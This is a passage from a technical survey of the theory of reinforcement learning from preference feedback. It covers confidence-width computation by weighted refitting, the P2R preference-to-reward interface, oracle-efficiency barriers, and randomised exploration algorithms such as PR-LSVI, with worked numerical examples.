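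This term adds up how much the expert could have gained by changing one action at each state that the learner visits. If every step of a ten-step task has an available action at least 0.05 better than the expert's, the learner eventually earns at least 0.5 more per episode than the expert. DAgger, a standard method in which the expert demonstrates actions, has no such guarantee. Earlier methods with such a guarantee need both rewards and the expert's actions.

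The result relies on the expert being better at judging actions than at choosing them. A chess player, for example, may recognise the stronger of two moves without being able to find it alone. But if annotators prefer whichever action they would have taken themselves, the learner can't use their comparisons to outperform the annotators.

### Finding the width by refitting

AURORA still has to compute $w_t$. Foster and colleagues showed how to find such widths in ordinary contextual bandits using only weighted least squares.

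Let $z$ be a context and a pair of actions, and let $R(f)$ be the sum in the definition of $\mathcal{F}_t$. The learner wants the highest value of $f(z)$ among functions with $R(f) \le \beta$. It adds one artificial example at $z$ with a target $c$ that no function in the class can reach, such as 2, gives this example a weight $w$, and refits:

$$f_w = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\; R(f) + w\,\big(f(z) - c\big)^2.$$

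A larger weight moves the prediction at $z$ closer to the target but worsens the fit to past data. The learner uses binary search to find a weight at which $R(f_w)$ is almost exactly $\beta$, and the prediction $f_w(z)$ is then the upper limit. A target below the range, such as −2, gives the lower limit. The width for that pair is the difference between the two limits.

The search works because both quantities change in only one direction as the weight grows. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification*, state this as a lemma. To prove it, write $q(f) = (f(z)-c)^2$ and take two weights $w < w'$. Each fit is the best one for its own weight, so

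$$R(f_w) + w\,q(f_w) \le R(f_{w'}) + w\,q(f_{w'}), \qquad R(f_{w'}) + w'q(f_{w'}) \le R(f_w) + w'q(f_w).$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(w'-w)\big(q(f_{w'}) - q(f_w)\big) \le 0$, so the heavier weight can't move the prediction away from the target. The first inequality then implies $R(f_{w'}) \ge R(f_w)$.

For a linear example, suppose $f_\theta(z) = \theta_1 z_1 + \theta_2 z_2$, where $z$ is the difference between the features of two actions. The learner has asked about 100 duels with $z = (1,0)$, for which the oracle predicted 0.5, and about four with $z = (0,1)$, for which it predicted 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the confidence set is

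$$100\,(\theta_1 - 0.5)^2 + 4\,(\theta_2 - 0.1)^2 \le 1.$$

If the next context has two actions with $z = (1,0)$, the prediction lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The first action is better under every function in the set, so the learner doesn't ask. For $z = (0,1)$, the prediction lies between −0.4 and 0.6, so either action could be better and the learner asks.

Refitting finds the same upper limit without the formula. With the target at 2, the refit gives $\theta_2 = (0.4 + 2w)/(4 + w)$:

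| Weight $w$ | Prediction at $(0,1)$ | $R(f_w)$ | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.58 | increase |
| 2 | 0.73 | 1.60 | decrease |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.07 | decrease |
| 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.82 | increase |
| 1.375 | 0.59 | 0.94 | increase |

The search converges to $w \approx 1.43$ and a prediction of 0.6.

Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and each pair has two limits. At about ten refits per limit, one round takes about 900 refits. These take little compute for a small linear model, but each refit of a neural network is a training run. The learner also needs the list of candidates. To test whether an action belongs on the list, Sekhari and colleagues alternate regression with gradient steps to search for a function in the set that ranks the action above all others.

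### Why the class must be convex

Foster and colleagues prove that the search reaches precision $\alpha$ after about $\log(1/\alpha)$ refits if the class is convex and closed under pointwise convergence. A class is convex if the average of any two members is also a member. The class of linear functions is convex, but a class of networks with a fixed architecture generally isn't, because representing the average of two networks can take a network twice as wide. Sekhari and colleagues describe AURORA as efficient for general classes given a regression oracle, but their argument in the appendix also assumes convexity.

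Suppose a class has only three functions, which predict 0, 0.6 and 1 at $z$ and have $R$ equal to 0, 0.9 and 1.2. With $\beta = 1$, the first two are in the confidence set, so the true upper limit is 0.6. With a target of 2, the refit returns the first function when the weight is below 0.4 and the third when it is above 0.4. The second function is never the best fit, so the search skips it. A convex class would also contain the averages of the first and third functions, and the prediction would rise smoothly through them as the weight increased.

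In this case the procedure of Foster and colleagues returns 1, the value from the heavier side. As long as the refits are exact, this kind of error only makes the limit too high. If a function in the set predicted a higher value than the refit, it would be closer to the target and fit the past data at least as well, so refitting would have returned that function instead. AURORA would make some unnecessary comparison queries, but it would not discard the best action.

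Gradient descent on a network removes this protection, because it can stop at a local optimum and return a limit that is too low, as it could for PbOP's bonus. A similar failure in the candidate search is worse, because it could wrongly leave only one candidate. AURORA would then stop requesting comparisons in that context and get no new data there to correct the mistake.

Foster and colleagues add that non-convex classes need about $1/\alpha$ refits, citing Krishnamurthy and colleagues. They seem to mean an early version of that paper, which assumed a finite class, because the November 2017 version assumes a compact convex one. A slower search is at least plausible for non-convex classes. In the three-function example, raising the target in small steps with a heavy weight would find the missing function at a target of 0.6, though each refit would still have to be exact.

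Neither paper ran the full search in its main experiments with flexible models. The method in the later version of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' paper needs on the order of $Kn^5$ regressions for $K$ labels and $n$ examples, or $10^{16}$ for ten labels and 1,000 examples. They call such methods too demanding for larger problems and instead estimated how far one update would move a linear model's prediction. Foster and colleagues tested RegCB on 18 datasets with linear models and boosted regression trees. For the trees, they fixed the structure at the start of each epoch and re-optimised only the leaf values, a problem with a closed-form solution. This version beat both baselines that use classification oracles, but sometimes lost to a bootstrap method that has no comparable guarantee.

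### Active Preference Optimization

AURORA decides whether to ask for a comparison on the prompt it receives. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) let the learner choose the prompt as well. Their algorithm, APO, requests a fixed number $T$ of comparisons, and they measure the final policy's suboptimality on its worst prompt.

The motivating example for this approach has $N$ prompts, one of which depends on a feature that the others don't reveal. A learner that samples far fewer than $N$ prompts at random will probably miss that prompt and choose the wrong response to it. With 10,000 prompts and 100 comparisons, this happens with probability at least 98%. The loss on that prompt is about 9.2 units of reward, but the average loss over all the prompts is less than 0.001, so the result depends on judging a policy by its worst prompt.

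For linear rewards, APO queries the prompt and pair of responses with the largest uncertainty, computed with a formula similar to the one for ellipsoids. With $d$ features of bounded size, the shortfall is of order $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $\kappa$ is the largest inverse slope of the preference curve.

The version for general functions uses the same kind of confidence set and bonus as PbOP. In each round it computes the largest disagreement for every remaining pair of responses to every remaining prompt, discards responses that clearly lose, and drops a prompt once only one response is left. Das and colleagues bound the shortfall by order $\sqrt{d_{\mathcal{F}}\log\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{F}}/T}$ but give no procedure for computing the disagreements. For a convex class, repeated regression could compute them. With 8,000 prompts, one pair per prompt and 20 refits per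 pair, choosing a single comparison would take 160,000 refits. A later section covers a query rule by Wu and Sun that uses randomisation instead.

Das and colleagues tested APO by applying a linear uncertainty formula to features from a language model. The first experiment used GPT-2 and film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. A reward model trained on 5% of the 5,000 available comparisons, selected by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. The second used Gemma 2B and a public dataset of dialogue preferences, with a larger reward model as the true reward. Das and colleagues filled more than half of the training pool with pairs whose rewards were close, to make careful selection matter. In both experiments, the policy trained with APO won about 60% of comparisons against the one trained on random samples.

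These results support choosing comparisons with varied features, but they don't test whether disagreement between fitted reward functions is a good way to choose them. The uncertainty formula in the practical algorithm uses only the features of the pairs already chosen, so if a fixed language model supplies the features, one could select all the comparisons before any pair is labelled.

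## Turning trajectory preferences into ordinary reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already exist for multi-step tasks with numerical rewards, and one could reuse them by converting comparisons into rewards. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) argues that standard methods such as Q-learning generally don't apply, because the learner never sees the rewards and can infer them only up to an unknown constant. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, showed that the constant is harmless. They place an interface between the annotators and a standard algorithm, which learns from slightly inaccurate rewards.

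The tasks are Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

### The preference-to-reward interface

The interface, P2R, starts by running a random policy once and keeping the result as a fixed baseline trajectory $\tau_0$. It also keeps a confidence set $\mathcal{B}$, which at first contains every reward function in the class. The standard algorithm explores as usual. When it requests the reward of a trajectory $\tau$, there are three cases:

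1. If the algorithm has requested this reward before, the interface returns the same number again.
2. If all members of $\mathcal{B}$ agree to within $2\varepsilon_0$ about the reward gap between $\tau$ and $\tau_0$, the interface returns $r(\tau) - r(\tau_0)$ for any $r$ in the set. No human is involved.
3. Otherwise, annotators compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ $m$ times. If $\tau$ wins a share $\bar o$ of these duels, the interface returns the gap $\hat r$ for which $\sigma(\hat r)$ is closest to $\bar o$.

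After each set of duels, the interface keeps only the functions that fit all the gaps measured so far:

$$\sum_{i} \big(r(\tau_i) - r(\tau_0) - \hat r_i\big)^2 \le \beta.$$

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, let B be the baseline. A request for A's reward needs no annotators, because $f_1$ and $f_2$ both put A 1 above B. The functions differ on C, which is 1 below B under $f_1$ and 2 above it under $f_2$. Annotators therefore compare C with B repeatedly, and C wins about 88% of the comparisons. The interface returns a reward close to 2 and discards $f_1$, after which it can answer every request without annotators.

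Every reward is too low by the same amount, $r^*(\tau_0)$, so every policy's value shifts equally and the best policy does not change.

However, most standard algorithms need a reward at every step. To use them, annotators must compare single state-action pairs. The shift then occurs once per step, which is still harmless because all episodes have the same length. If annotators compare only whole trajectories, the algorithm behind the interface must learn from one reward per episode, and few efficient algorithms can do this.

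### How much reward error the algorithm must tolerate

Wang and colleagues call an algorithm $g(\varepsilon)$-robust if it still finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best when every reward is off by up to $g(\varepsilon)$. When the states and actions fit in a table, every algorithm has this property with $g(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon/(4H)$ if its target accuracy is set to $\varepsilon/2$ instead of $\varepsilon$. Errors of that size add up to at most $\varepsilon/4$ over $H$ steps, so they change the difference in value between two policies by at most $\varepsilon/2$.

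Another conversion works for any algorithm. It replaces each reward with a random choice between $2H$ and $-2H$ whose average is the original reward, so a small error in the reward only slightly changes the probability of each choice. If the algorithm needs $C$ episodes, errors of up to $1/C$ change the probability of any record of rewards by a factor of at most $e$, so failures remain rare.

Let $\alpha$ be the smallest slope of $\sigma$ over the possible reward gaps, and let $d$ be the eluder dimension of the reward class after adding all constant shifts. With $\varepsilon_0 = g(\varepsilon)/2$, the learner needs no more episodes than the standard algorithm would need with real rewards, and the number of comparisons is at most

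$$\tilde O\left(\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\varepsilon)^2}\right).$$

One factor of $d$ comes from the number of trajectories that annotators have to judge. They see a trajectory only when two functions in $\mathcal{B}$ disagree about it by at least $2\varepsilon_0$. At least one of those functions must then be wrong by at least $\varepsilon_0$ despite fitting every earlier measurement, and the eluder dimension limits how often this can happen. The other factor comes from $m$, because the interface must measure each gap to within about $\varepsilon_0/\sqrt{d}$ to keep the true function in the set, which takes on the order of $d/(\alpha^2\varepsilon_0^2)$ duels.

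Suppose a task has ten states, two actions and ten steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and we want a policy whose total reward is within 1 of the best. The standard algorithm UCBVI-BF, which adds an exploration bonus to dynamic programming, needs about 20,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. P2R needs about a million comparisons of single steps, or 50,000 for each state-action pair. Measuring the reward afresh at each of the 200,000 steps in those episodes would take about 500 million comparisons.

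Wang and colleagues' claim that the number of comparisons doesn't scale with the number of episodes holds for UCBVI-BF, but not for an algorithm that gets its robustness from the random-reward conversion. With $C$ episodes, that algorithm's tolerance is $1/C$, so the bound on comparisons grows with $C^2$. For 20,000 episodes, reducing the tolerance from about 1/10 to 1/20,000 would multiply the bound by four million.

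### The cost of a fixed baseline

The factor $1/\alpha^2$ is about 26 in this example, because the logistic curve is fairly steep at a gap of 1. For whole trajectories the gap can reach 10, and the factor is then about 490 million.

The factor is this large because the baseline comes from a random policy and is probably poor. A trajectory 9 units better than the baseline loses to it once in about 8,100 duels, and a trajectory 10 units better loses once in about 22,000. Annotators would need tens of thousands of duels to tell the two apart this way. If they compared the two directly, the better one would win 73% of the time. Ben Yahmed and colleagues show that, in one-step problems, a learner that chooses its pairs well needs about as much data from preferences as from direct rewards, with no extra penalty for the flat parts of the curve. Learning from comparisons can therefore avoid the large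 factor, at least in that setting.

P2R also assumes that repeated duels between the same two trajectories have independent outcomes, but one person who judges the same pair 50,000 times will probably give the same answer almost every time. Wang and colleagues raise this problem when they discuss asking annotators to rank many copies of two items at once.

The interface must know the curve $\sigma$ as well. Suppose that outcome $s_1$ beats $s_2$ in 70% of duels, $s_2$ beats $s_3$ in 80%, and $s_1$ beats $s_3$ in 90.3%. The logistic curve explains these numbers with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A curve that is straight up to a gap of 0.3 and flatter beyond it explains them with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. The learner must choose between getting $s_2$ for certain and a gamble that gives $s_1$ with probability 0.61 and $s_3$ otherwise. The certain outcome is better under the logistic rewards,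 but the gamble is better under the others, and no number of comparisons can settle which is right. (The published version of this example has the gamble's two probabilities the other way round, which would make the certain outcome better in both cases.)

Perfectly consistent annotators cause a similar problem. If $s_1$ always beats $s_2$ and $s_2$ always beats $s_3$, the comparisons reveal the order of the rewards but not their sizes, and the value of a gamble depends on the sizes. In text generation the transitions are deterministic, so the order is enough to identify the best response to a prompt, but not to optimise the KL-regularised objective, which also depends on the sizes.

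### Likelihood in place of reward labels

Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm, P-OMLE, that never converts comparisons into rewards. It keeps all pairs of a reward function and a transition model that give the observed data a high enough likelihood. In each round it picks the policy and the pair with the largest predicted advantage over the baseline, runs the policy, and requests a single comparison of the resulting trajectory with $\tau_0$. The number of comparisons grows linearly with the eluder dimension of the reward class, whereas P2R's grows with the cube of that dimension for the same kind of task. However, P-OMLE also needs comparisons while it is still learning the transitions.

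Another version handles general preferences, including cycles. Its target is a von Neumann winner, the unbeaten mixture of policies that Dudík and colleagues also seek. Wang and colleagues point out that PbOP has the same target, because Chen and colleagues assume that an unbeaten policy exists, and one always does when policies can randomise.

In each round, this algorithm does the following:

- It searches the confidence set for the policy, preference function and transition model with the highest win rate against the policy's worst opponent.
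- It searches again for the opponent, function and model that give this policy the lowest win rate.
- It runs both policies, requests one comparison of their trajectories, and removes functions and models whose likelihood is now too low.

The algorithm outputs a random mixture of the policies from all rounds. The slope $\alpha$ doesn't appear in the bound because the algorithm predicts win probabilities directly.

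If preferences depend only on the final state, a much simpler method works. Two copies of a learner play against each other, and at the end of each episode the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets 0. Each copy's rewards change from one episode to the next because its opponent keeps learning, but algorithms for such "adversarial MDPs" already exist. Since the path to the final state doesn't matter, a policy can be the best reply to an opponent without remembering that path. This removes the need for the history-dependent policies that cause difficulties for PbOP.

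| Method | What annotators compare | Comparisons, up to logarithms | Efficient computation shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2R with UCBVI-BF | single steps | $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ | yes |
| P2R with GOLF | single steps | $d_{\mathrm{BE}}\,d^2H^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ | no |
| P2R with OMLE | whole trajectories | $d^3/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ | no |
| Two adversarial learners, tabular | final states | $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | yes |
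| Optimistic likelihood, general preferences | whole trajectories | order $1/\varepsilon^2$, times the complexity of both classes | no |

GOLF and OMLE are optimistic algorithms for general function classes. The Bellman-eluder dimension, $d_{\mathrm{BE}}$, is a version of the eluder dimension for value functions.

For the ten-state task, the two adversarial learners need about 20 million comparisons to find a policy that no opponent beats more than 55% of the time. They also run in polynomial time in linear MDPs, where transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, but the bound is then of order $d^7H^{14}/\varepsilon^7$. With ten features, ten steps and the same accuracy, this is $10^{28}$. In text generation, the final state contains the whole response, so the condition on preferences always holds, but there are as many final states as possible responses.

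When the classes are neural networks, two parts of P2R's computation are difficult. The interface must find the largest disagreement in its confidence set, as PbOP and AURORA do, and the reinforcement learning algorithm used with it may be just as hard to run. *Maximize to Explore* (2023) notes that most reinforcement learning algorithms for general classes either solve a constrained optimisation problem over a data-dependent set or sample from a complicated distribution over hypotheses.

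### Why good oracles are not enough

Dealing with the preferences therefore leaves the problem of exploring a multi-step task. Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, studied this problem with numerical rewards. The learner sees observations such as images, and each image comes from one of a small number of hidden states. It has a class of policies and a class of value functions, which predict future reward, and can call three oracles:

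- a classification oracle, like the one that Dudík and colleagues use;
- a linear programming oracle, which finds the value function that maximises a linear objective under linear constraints;
- a least-squares oracle for value functions.

At the time, OLIVE was the only algorithm known to learn in a polynomial number of episodes when the hidden states change at random. It picks the policy and value function with the highest predicted reward among those that satisfy constraints from past data. Each constraint requires the value at one step to equal, on average, the reward plus the value at the next step.

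Dann and colleagues prove that OLIVE can't run with polynomially many oracle calls and basic operations unless P = NP. They show that OLIVE's optimisation is NP-hard even in tasks whose states fit in a table, where all three oracles run in polynomial time. Polynomially many calls and operations would therefore solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. PbOP lacks a comparable proof that it is intractable.

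If the policy is fixed, OLIVE's constraints are linear in the value function, so the linear programming oracle could handle them. But OLIVE has to choose the policy and the values together, and the policy determines which recorded steps count towards each constraint. The hardness comes from this joint choice rather than from the tabular tasks themselves, which UCBVI-BF solves efficiently.

Dann and colleagues avoid the joint choice in their own algorithm, VALOR, which works when hidden states change deterministically, so the learner can return to a hidden state by repeating the actions that led there. VALOR explores the tree of action sequences depth-first. At each new branch, it uses the linear programming oracle to find the highest and lowest values consistent with past data. If the two agree, it doesn't explore that branch further.

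With ten hidden states per step, two actions, ten steps and an error of 0.1, VALOR makes roughly 30,000 oracle calls, ignoring constants and logarithms. Its bound on the number of episodes is about $2 \times 10^{16}$, which is too large to be useful even though the algorithm is oracle-efficient.

Researchers have since found oracle-efficient algorithms for random hidden transitions too, but these rely on different oracles. In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster (2025) look for the weakest oracles that suffice. They study Block MDPs, where an unknown function from a given class maps each observation to its hidden state. The learner tries to find policies that reach every hidden state as often as possible.

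They compare two regression problems. In one-context regression, the learner predicts a number that depends on the hidden state behind one observation, such as the future reward from the room in a picture. In two-context regression, the number depends on the hidden states behind two observations, such as how likely one room is to come directly after another. Their main results are:

| Setting | Result |
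|---|---|
| Block MDP, each episode starts from the beginning | Two-context regression is sufficient and necessary, under a mild condition on the class. |
| Block MDP, learner can return to any earlier observation | One-context regression is sufficient and nearly necessary, under the same condition. |
| Low-rank MDP, a more general family | The analogue of one-context regression is insufficient under a cryptographic assumption, even if the learner can return to earlier observations. |

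Rohatgi and Foster cite earlier work showing that one-context regression isn't always enough in the first setting, again under a cryptographic assumption. So even a perfect oracle for fitting value functions may not make exploration tractable. These barriers are stronger than the one for OLIVE because, at least for some classes, they rule out every efficient algorithm that relies only on the given oracle. They also assume less of the oracle, which only has to predict well on independent data from a true function in the class, whereas Dann and colleagues' oracles must optimise over any dataset.

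A language model can restart from any partial text it has already produced, which gives it the stronger form of access. But the positive results require a small number of hidden states, and nobody has shown that text has this structure. A later section covers how the base model can make exploration computable.

### Recursive Trajectory-based Preference Q-Learning

Mao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, return to comparisons of whole trajectories. They introduce Recursive Trajectory-based Preference Q-Learning (RTPQ) and prove regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for general function classes. The bound depends on a new measure, the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension, which accounts for both the length of trajectories and the fact that feedback compares two of them. For linear MDPs this measure is of order $dH$, and the regret is

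$$\tilde O\big(dH\sqrt{T}\,\max(H^{3/2},\, 1/c)\big),$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the problem. If $c$ is the smallest slope of the preference curve, as its place in the formula suggests, $1/c$ is about 22,000 for ten-step trajectories with reward gaps of up to 10, while $H^{3/2}$ is only 32.

Mao and colleagues describe this as the first general, near-optimal guarantee for preference-based learning with broad function classes. PbOP already achieved the $\sqrt{T}$ rate in 2022, and *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF* (2025) gives a bound of the same order in terms of the Bellman-eluder dimension. The new contribution is a measure that covers trajectory-level and comparative feedback together and recovers the best known rates for dueling bandits and for learning from a single reward per episode.

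The abstract calls RTPQ "simple and provably efficient", but supports this only with regret bounds and mentions neither a running time nor an oracle. A regret bound establishes only statistical efficiency. OLIVE, for example, needs few episodes, but its planning step is NP-hard. Algorithms with eluder-type bounds usually search a confidence set or sample from a posterior, so the regret bound does not imply that RTPQ is computationally efficient or even oracle-efficient.

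*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) credits Wu and Sun (2023) with the first efficiently implementable preference-based algorithm for linear MDPs. The algorithm adds random noise to avoid the search over policies.

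## Random perturbation in place of optimism

PbOP explores by searching a confidence set for the most favourable functions. Exploration takes much less computation if the algorithm instead adds random noise to the fitted reward and plans as if the noisy reward were true. If the noise is large enough, the noisy reward is optimistic in a fixed share of rounds, which suffices to bound the regret.

Suppose a learner estimates that response A is 0.3 better than response B, with a standard deviation of 0.2. It draws a number from a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation, then picks A if the number is positive and B if it is negative. It therefore picks B about once in 15 rounds. The learner explores less as its estimate becomes more precise. If more data reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 and the estimate stays at 0.3, it picks B only about once in 740 rounds.

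The learner can compare its current choice with the previous round's choice. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the two differ in about 12% of rounds. In the other rounds, the learner compares a response with itself and gains no information.

### Why occasional optimism is enough

Abeille and Lazaric (2016), in *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited*, developed the main argument for bandits with linear rewards, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues adapted it to comparisons of trajectories. It starts from the ellipsoid described earlier, which has centre $\hat\theta_t$ and radius $\rho_t$ and contains the true parameter $\theta^*$ with high probability. The learner draws

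$$\tilde\theta_t \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\hat\theta_t,\; \rho_t^2\, V_t^{-1}\big),$$

so the noise is largest in directions in which past pairs differed little. It finds the best policy $\pi_t$ for $\tilde\theta_t$ and compares it with the previous round's policy $\pi_t'$. Let

$$G_t(\theta) = \max_\pi\, \langle \theta,\, \phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi_t')\rangle$$

be the largest possible improvement over $\pi_t'$ if $\theta$ were the true parameter. An optimistic learner would maximise $G_t$ over the whole ellipsoid, which is the convex maximisation that makes optimism hard. The random draw only has to match that maximum some of the time.

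We can show this by rescaling the parameters so that the ellipsoid becomes a ball of radius 1 and the draw becomes a standard normal vector. $G_t$ is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions, so its maximum over the ball is attained at some point $u$ on the surface. Beyond the plane that touches the ball at $u$, $G_t$ is at least as large as at $u$, because a convex function never falls below its tangent at $u$, and the tangent cannot slope downwards in that direction. A standard normal vector lands beyond the plane with probability 16%, regardless of the number of features. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use a looser bound of 8.6%. So if the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$, then $G_t(\tilde\theta_t) \ge G_t(\theta^*)$ in at least 16% of draws.

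The regret of $\pi_t$ splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{G_t(\theta^*) - G_t(\tilde\theta_t)}_{\text{pessimism}} \;+\; \underbrace{\langle \tilde\theta_t - \theta^*,\; \phi(\pi_t) - \phi(\pi_t')\rangle}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

The estimation error is at most the distance between $\tilde\theta_t$ and $\theta^*$ times the width

$$w_t = \|\phi(\pi_t) - \phi(\pi_t')\|_{V_t^{-1}},$$

which measures how little past data reveal about the pair that the learner is about to compare.

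The pessimism term is never positive for an optimistic algorithm. Here it can be positive in most rounds, but the optimistic draws limit its size. $G_t(\theta^*)$ is at most the average of $G_t(\tilde\theta_t)$ over optimistic draws. With high probability, every draw stays within a somewhat larger ellipsoid, so $G_t(\tilde\theta_t)$ falls below this average by at most a multiple of the average width over optimistic draws. Optimistic draws make up at least 16% of all draws, so their average width is at most about six times the overall average. Both parts of the regret are therefore small unless the learner is, on average, about to make an informative comparison.

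Each comparison reduces the width of similar pairs in later rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, the widths sum to order $\sqrt{dT}$ over $T$ rounds, so regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$. In each round the learner plans for one linear reward instead of searching the ellipsoid. Dynamic programming can do this planning when the states and actions fit in a table and the transitions are known.

### How large the noise must be

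The argument requires noise as wide as the confidence set, which is wider than the uncertainty of any single estimate. In the example with two responses, a 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly −0.1 to 0.7. If B is actually 0.1 better than A, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 produces a draw that favours B by at least that much only 2.3% of the time. A standard deviation of 0.4 raises this to 16%, but it makes the learner pick B in 23% of draws when A is better.

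The difference grows with the number of features, because the proof must allow for an error in any direction. With 100 features, the combined error is typically about ten standard errors long. If all of it lay in the direction that decides between two policies, noise of one standard error would correct it with a probability of about $10^{-23}$. With $d$ features, the learner therefore has to increase the noise by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. Abeille and Lazaric's regret bound is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, which is $\sqrt{d}$ times the bound for optimism, or ten times for 100 features.

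*When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* (Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke, 2025) discusses lower bounds showing that linear Thompson sampling can have linear regret when its noise is too small. The bounds use problems with a "trap" action that incurs regret and provides no information. A learner with too little noise keeps choosing the trap and never gets the data that would correct its mistake. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that the paper also removes the extra $\sqrt{d}$ for certain classes of linear bandits, but its assumptions don't directly apply to learning from trajectory comparisons.

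### A polynomial-time algorithm for linear MDPs

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, apply this idea to linear MDPs whose rewards are also linear in the $d$ known features. Their algorithm, PR-LSVI, adds noise in two places. In each round it does the following:

1. It fits the reward parameter to all past comparisons by maximum likelihood and adds Gaussian noise. The noise is larger in directions in which the compared trajectories differed little.
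2. It works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the value of what happens next by least squares and adds fresh Gaussian noise to that estimate.
3. It picks the action with the highest noisy value in every state, runs this policy and the previous round's policy, and decides whether to ask for a comparison.

The noise in the first step keeps planning tractable. A trajectory's noisy reward is still a sum of per-step rewards, so dynamic programming works, unlike with the exploration bonus described earlier.

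In the second step, the noisy estimate of future value can be extremely large for a state and action with little data. PR-LSVI replaces the estimate there with the largest possible future reward, and blends the two at intermediate levels of uncertainty. Capping every estimate at this maximum would bias the noise and break the proof.

Optimism now requires both the reward noise and the value noise to outweigh the corresponding estimation errors. Each does so with probability at least 16%, so the estimate is optimistic with probability at least 2.5%. The proof also requires the comparison policy to be independent of the current noise, so PR-LSVI uses the previous round's policy. Wu and Sun suggest that this choice also helps in practice, because two trajectories from the same policy become more alike as the policy becomes more deterministic.

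PR-LSVI asks for a comparison when two random draws of the reward parameter would disagree enough about the two trajectories. With $x = \phi(\tau) - \phi(\tau')$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\big[\,|\langle \theta - \theta',\, x\rangle|\,\big] > \varepsilon,$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are independent draws from the distribution in the first step. The learner can estimate the left side by drawing many pairs and averaging, without finding the largest disagreement in a confidence set as AURORA does. If the noisy reward gap has a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected disagreement is about 0.23. For two identical trajectories it is zero, so the learner doesn't waste a query on them.

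With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, the regret and the number of queries satisfy

$$R_T \lesssim \varepsilon T\sqrt{d} + d^3 H^{5/2}\gamma\sqrt{T} + d^{17/2}H^{11/2}\gamma^3, \qquad Q_T \lesssim \frac{d^4\gamma^4}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\gamma = \sqrt{\kappa + B^2}$, with $\kappa$ the inverse slope as before and $B$ a bound on the size of the reward parameter. Ignoring factors other than $T$, setting $\varepsilon = T^{-b}$ for some $b \le 1/2$ gives regret of order $T^{1-b}$ and $T^{2b}$ queries. With $b = 1/4$ and a million rounds, that is regret of about 32,000 and about 1,000 queries. The lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues shows that no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off in $T$. At $b = 1/2$ the regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, but the query bound allows a comparison in every round.

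The other factors are much too large for the bounds to be useful in practice. With ten features and ten steps, the last term of the regret bound is $10^{14}$ before multiplying by $\gamma^3$. Wu and Sun acknowledge that these factors may be loose, and they report no experiments.

The running time is the stronger result. With a finite number of actions, every part of PR-LSVI takes time polynomial in the number of features, steps and actions, except possibly the maximum-likelihood fit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that fit is a concave problem, so it also takes polynomial time, and PR-LSVI is efficient without assuming an oracle. Wu and Sun say it is the first preference-based algorithm with both sublinear worst-case regret and polynomial running time, even for tasks whose states and actions fit in a table.

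### The nonlinear version needs a posterior

For general reward and transition classes, Wu and Sun give a different algorithm, PbTS, based on Thompson sampling. It draws a reward function and a transition model from their posteriors instead of adding noise to a fit. The posteriors weight each candidate by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data. PbTS then finds the best policy for the two draws and compares it with the previous policy. The query rule is the same, except that it uses draws from the reward posterior in place of noisy parameters.

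The guarantee is also of a different kind. It bounds Bayesian regret, the average over problems drawn from a prior that the learner knows. The true reward is then as likely as the sampled one to take any given value, so the proof needs neither optimism nor extra noise. However, regret can be much larger on a particular problem that the prior treats as unlikely. The bound is

$$\tilde O\Big( \varepsilon T + H^2 d_{\mathcal{P}}\sqrt{T\,\iota_{\mathcal{P}}} + \kappa\, d_{\mathcal{R}}\sqrt{T\,\iota_{\mathcal{R}}} \Big),$$

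where $d_{\mathcal{P}}$ and $d_{\mathcal{R}}$ are eluder dimensions for transitions and for reward differences, and $\iota_{\mathcal{P}}$ and $\iota_{\mathcal{R}}$ measure the logarithm of the size of each class. The eluder dimensions here add up absolute differences instead of squared ones, which can only make them smaller.

This result does not give a polynomial-time algorithm. Wu and Sun assume an oracle for the posterior, which they call the computational bottleneck. For the class of $2^{100}$ networks, computing the posterior directly is as infeasible as enumeration. PbTS also needs a planner that can find the best policy for any sampled model. Wu and Sun point to bootstrapping, which earlier work used to approximate posterior draws with good results on standard benchmarks, but their theorem requires draws from the true posterior.

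### Leaving the planning to an RL oracle

PR-LSVI contains its own planner, which works only in linear MDPs. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues keep the linear reward but use an RL oracle for planning, so their algorithm, Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), applies to any MDP with such an oracle. In each round, RPO fits the reward by maximum likelihood, draws a noisy parameter, uses the oracle to find a near-optimal policy, and compares one trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy.

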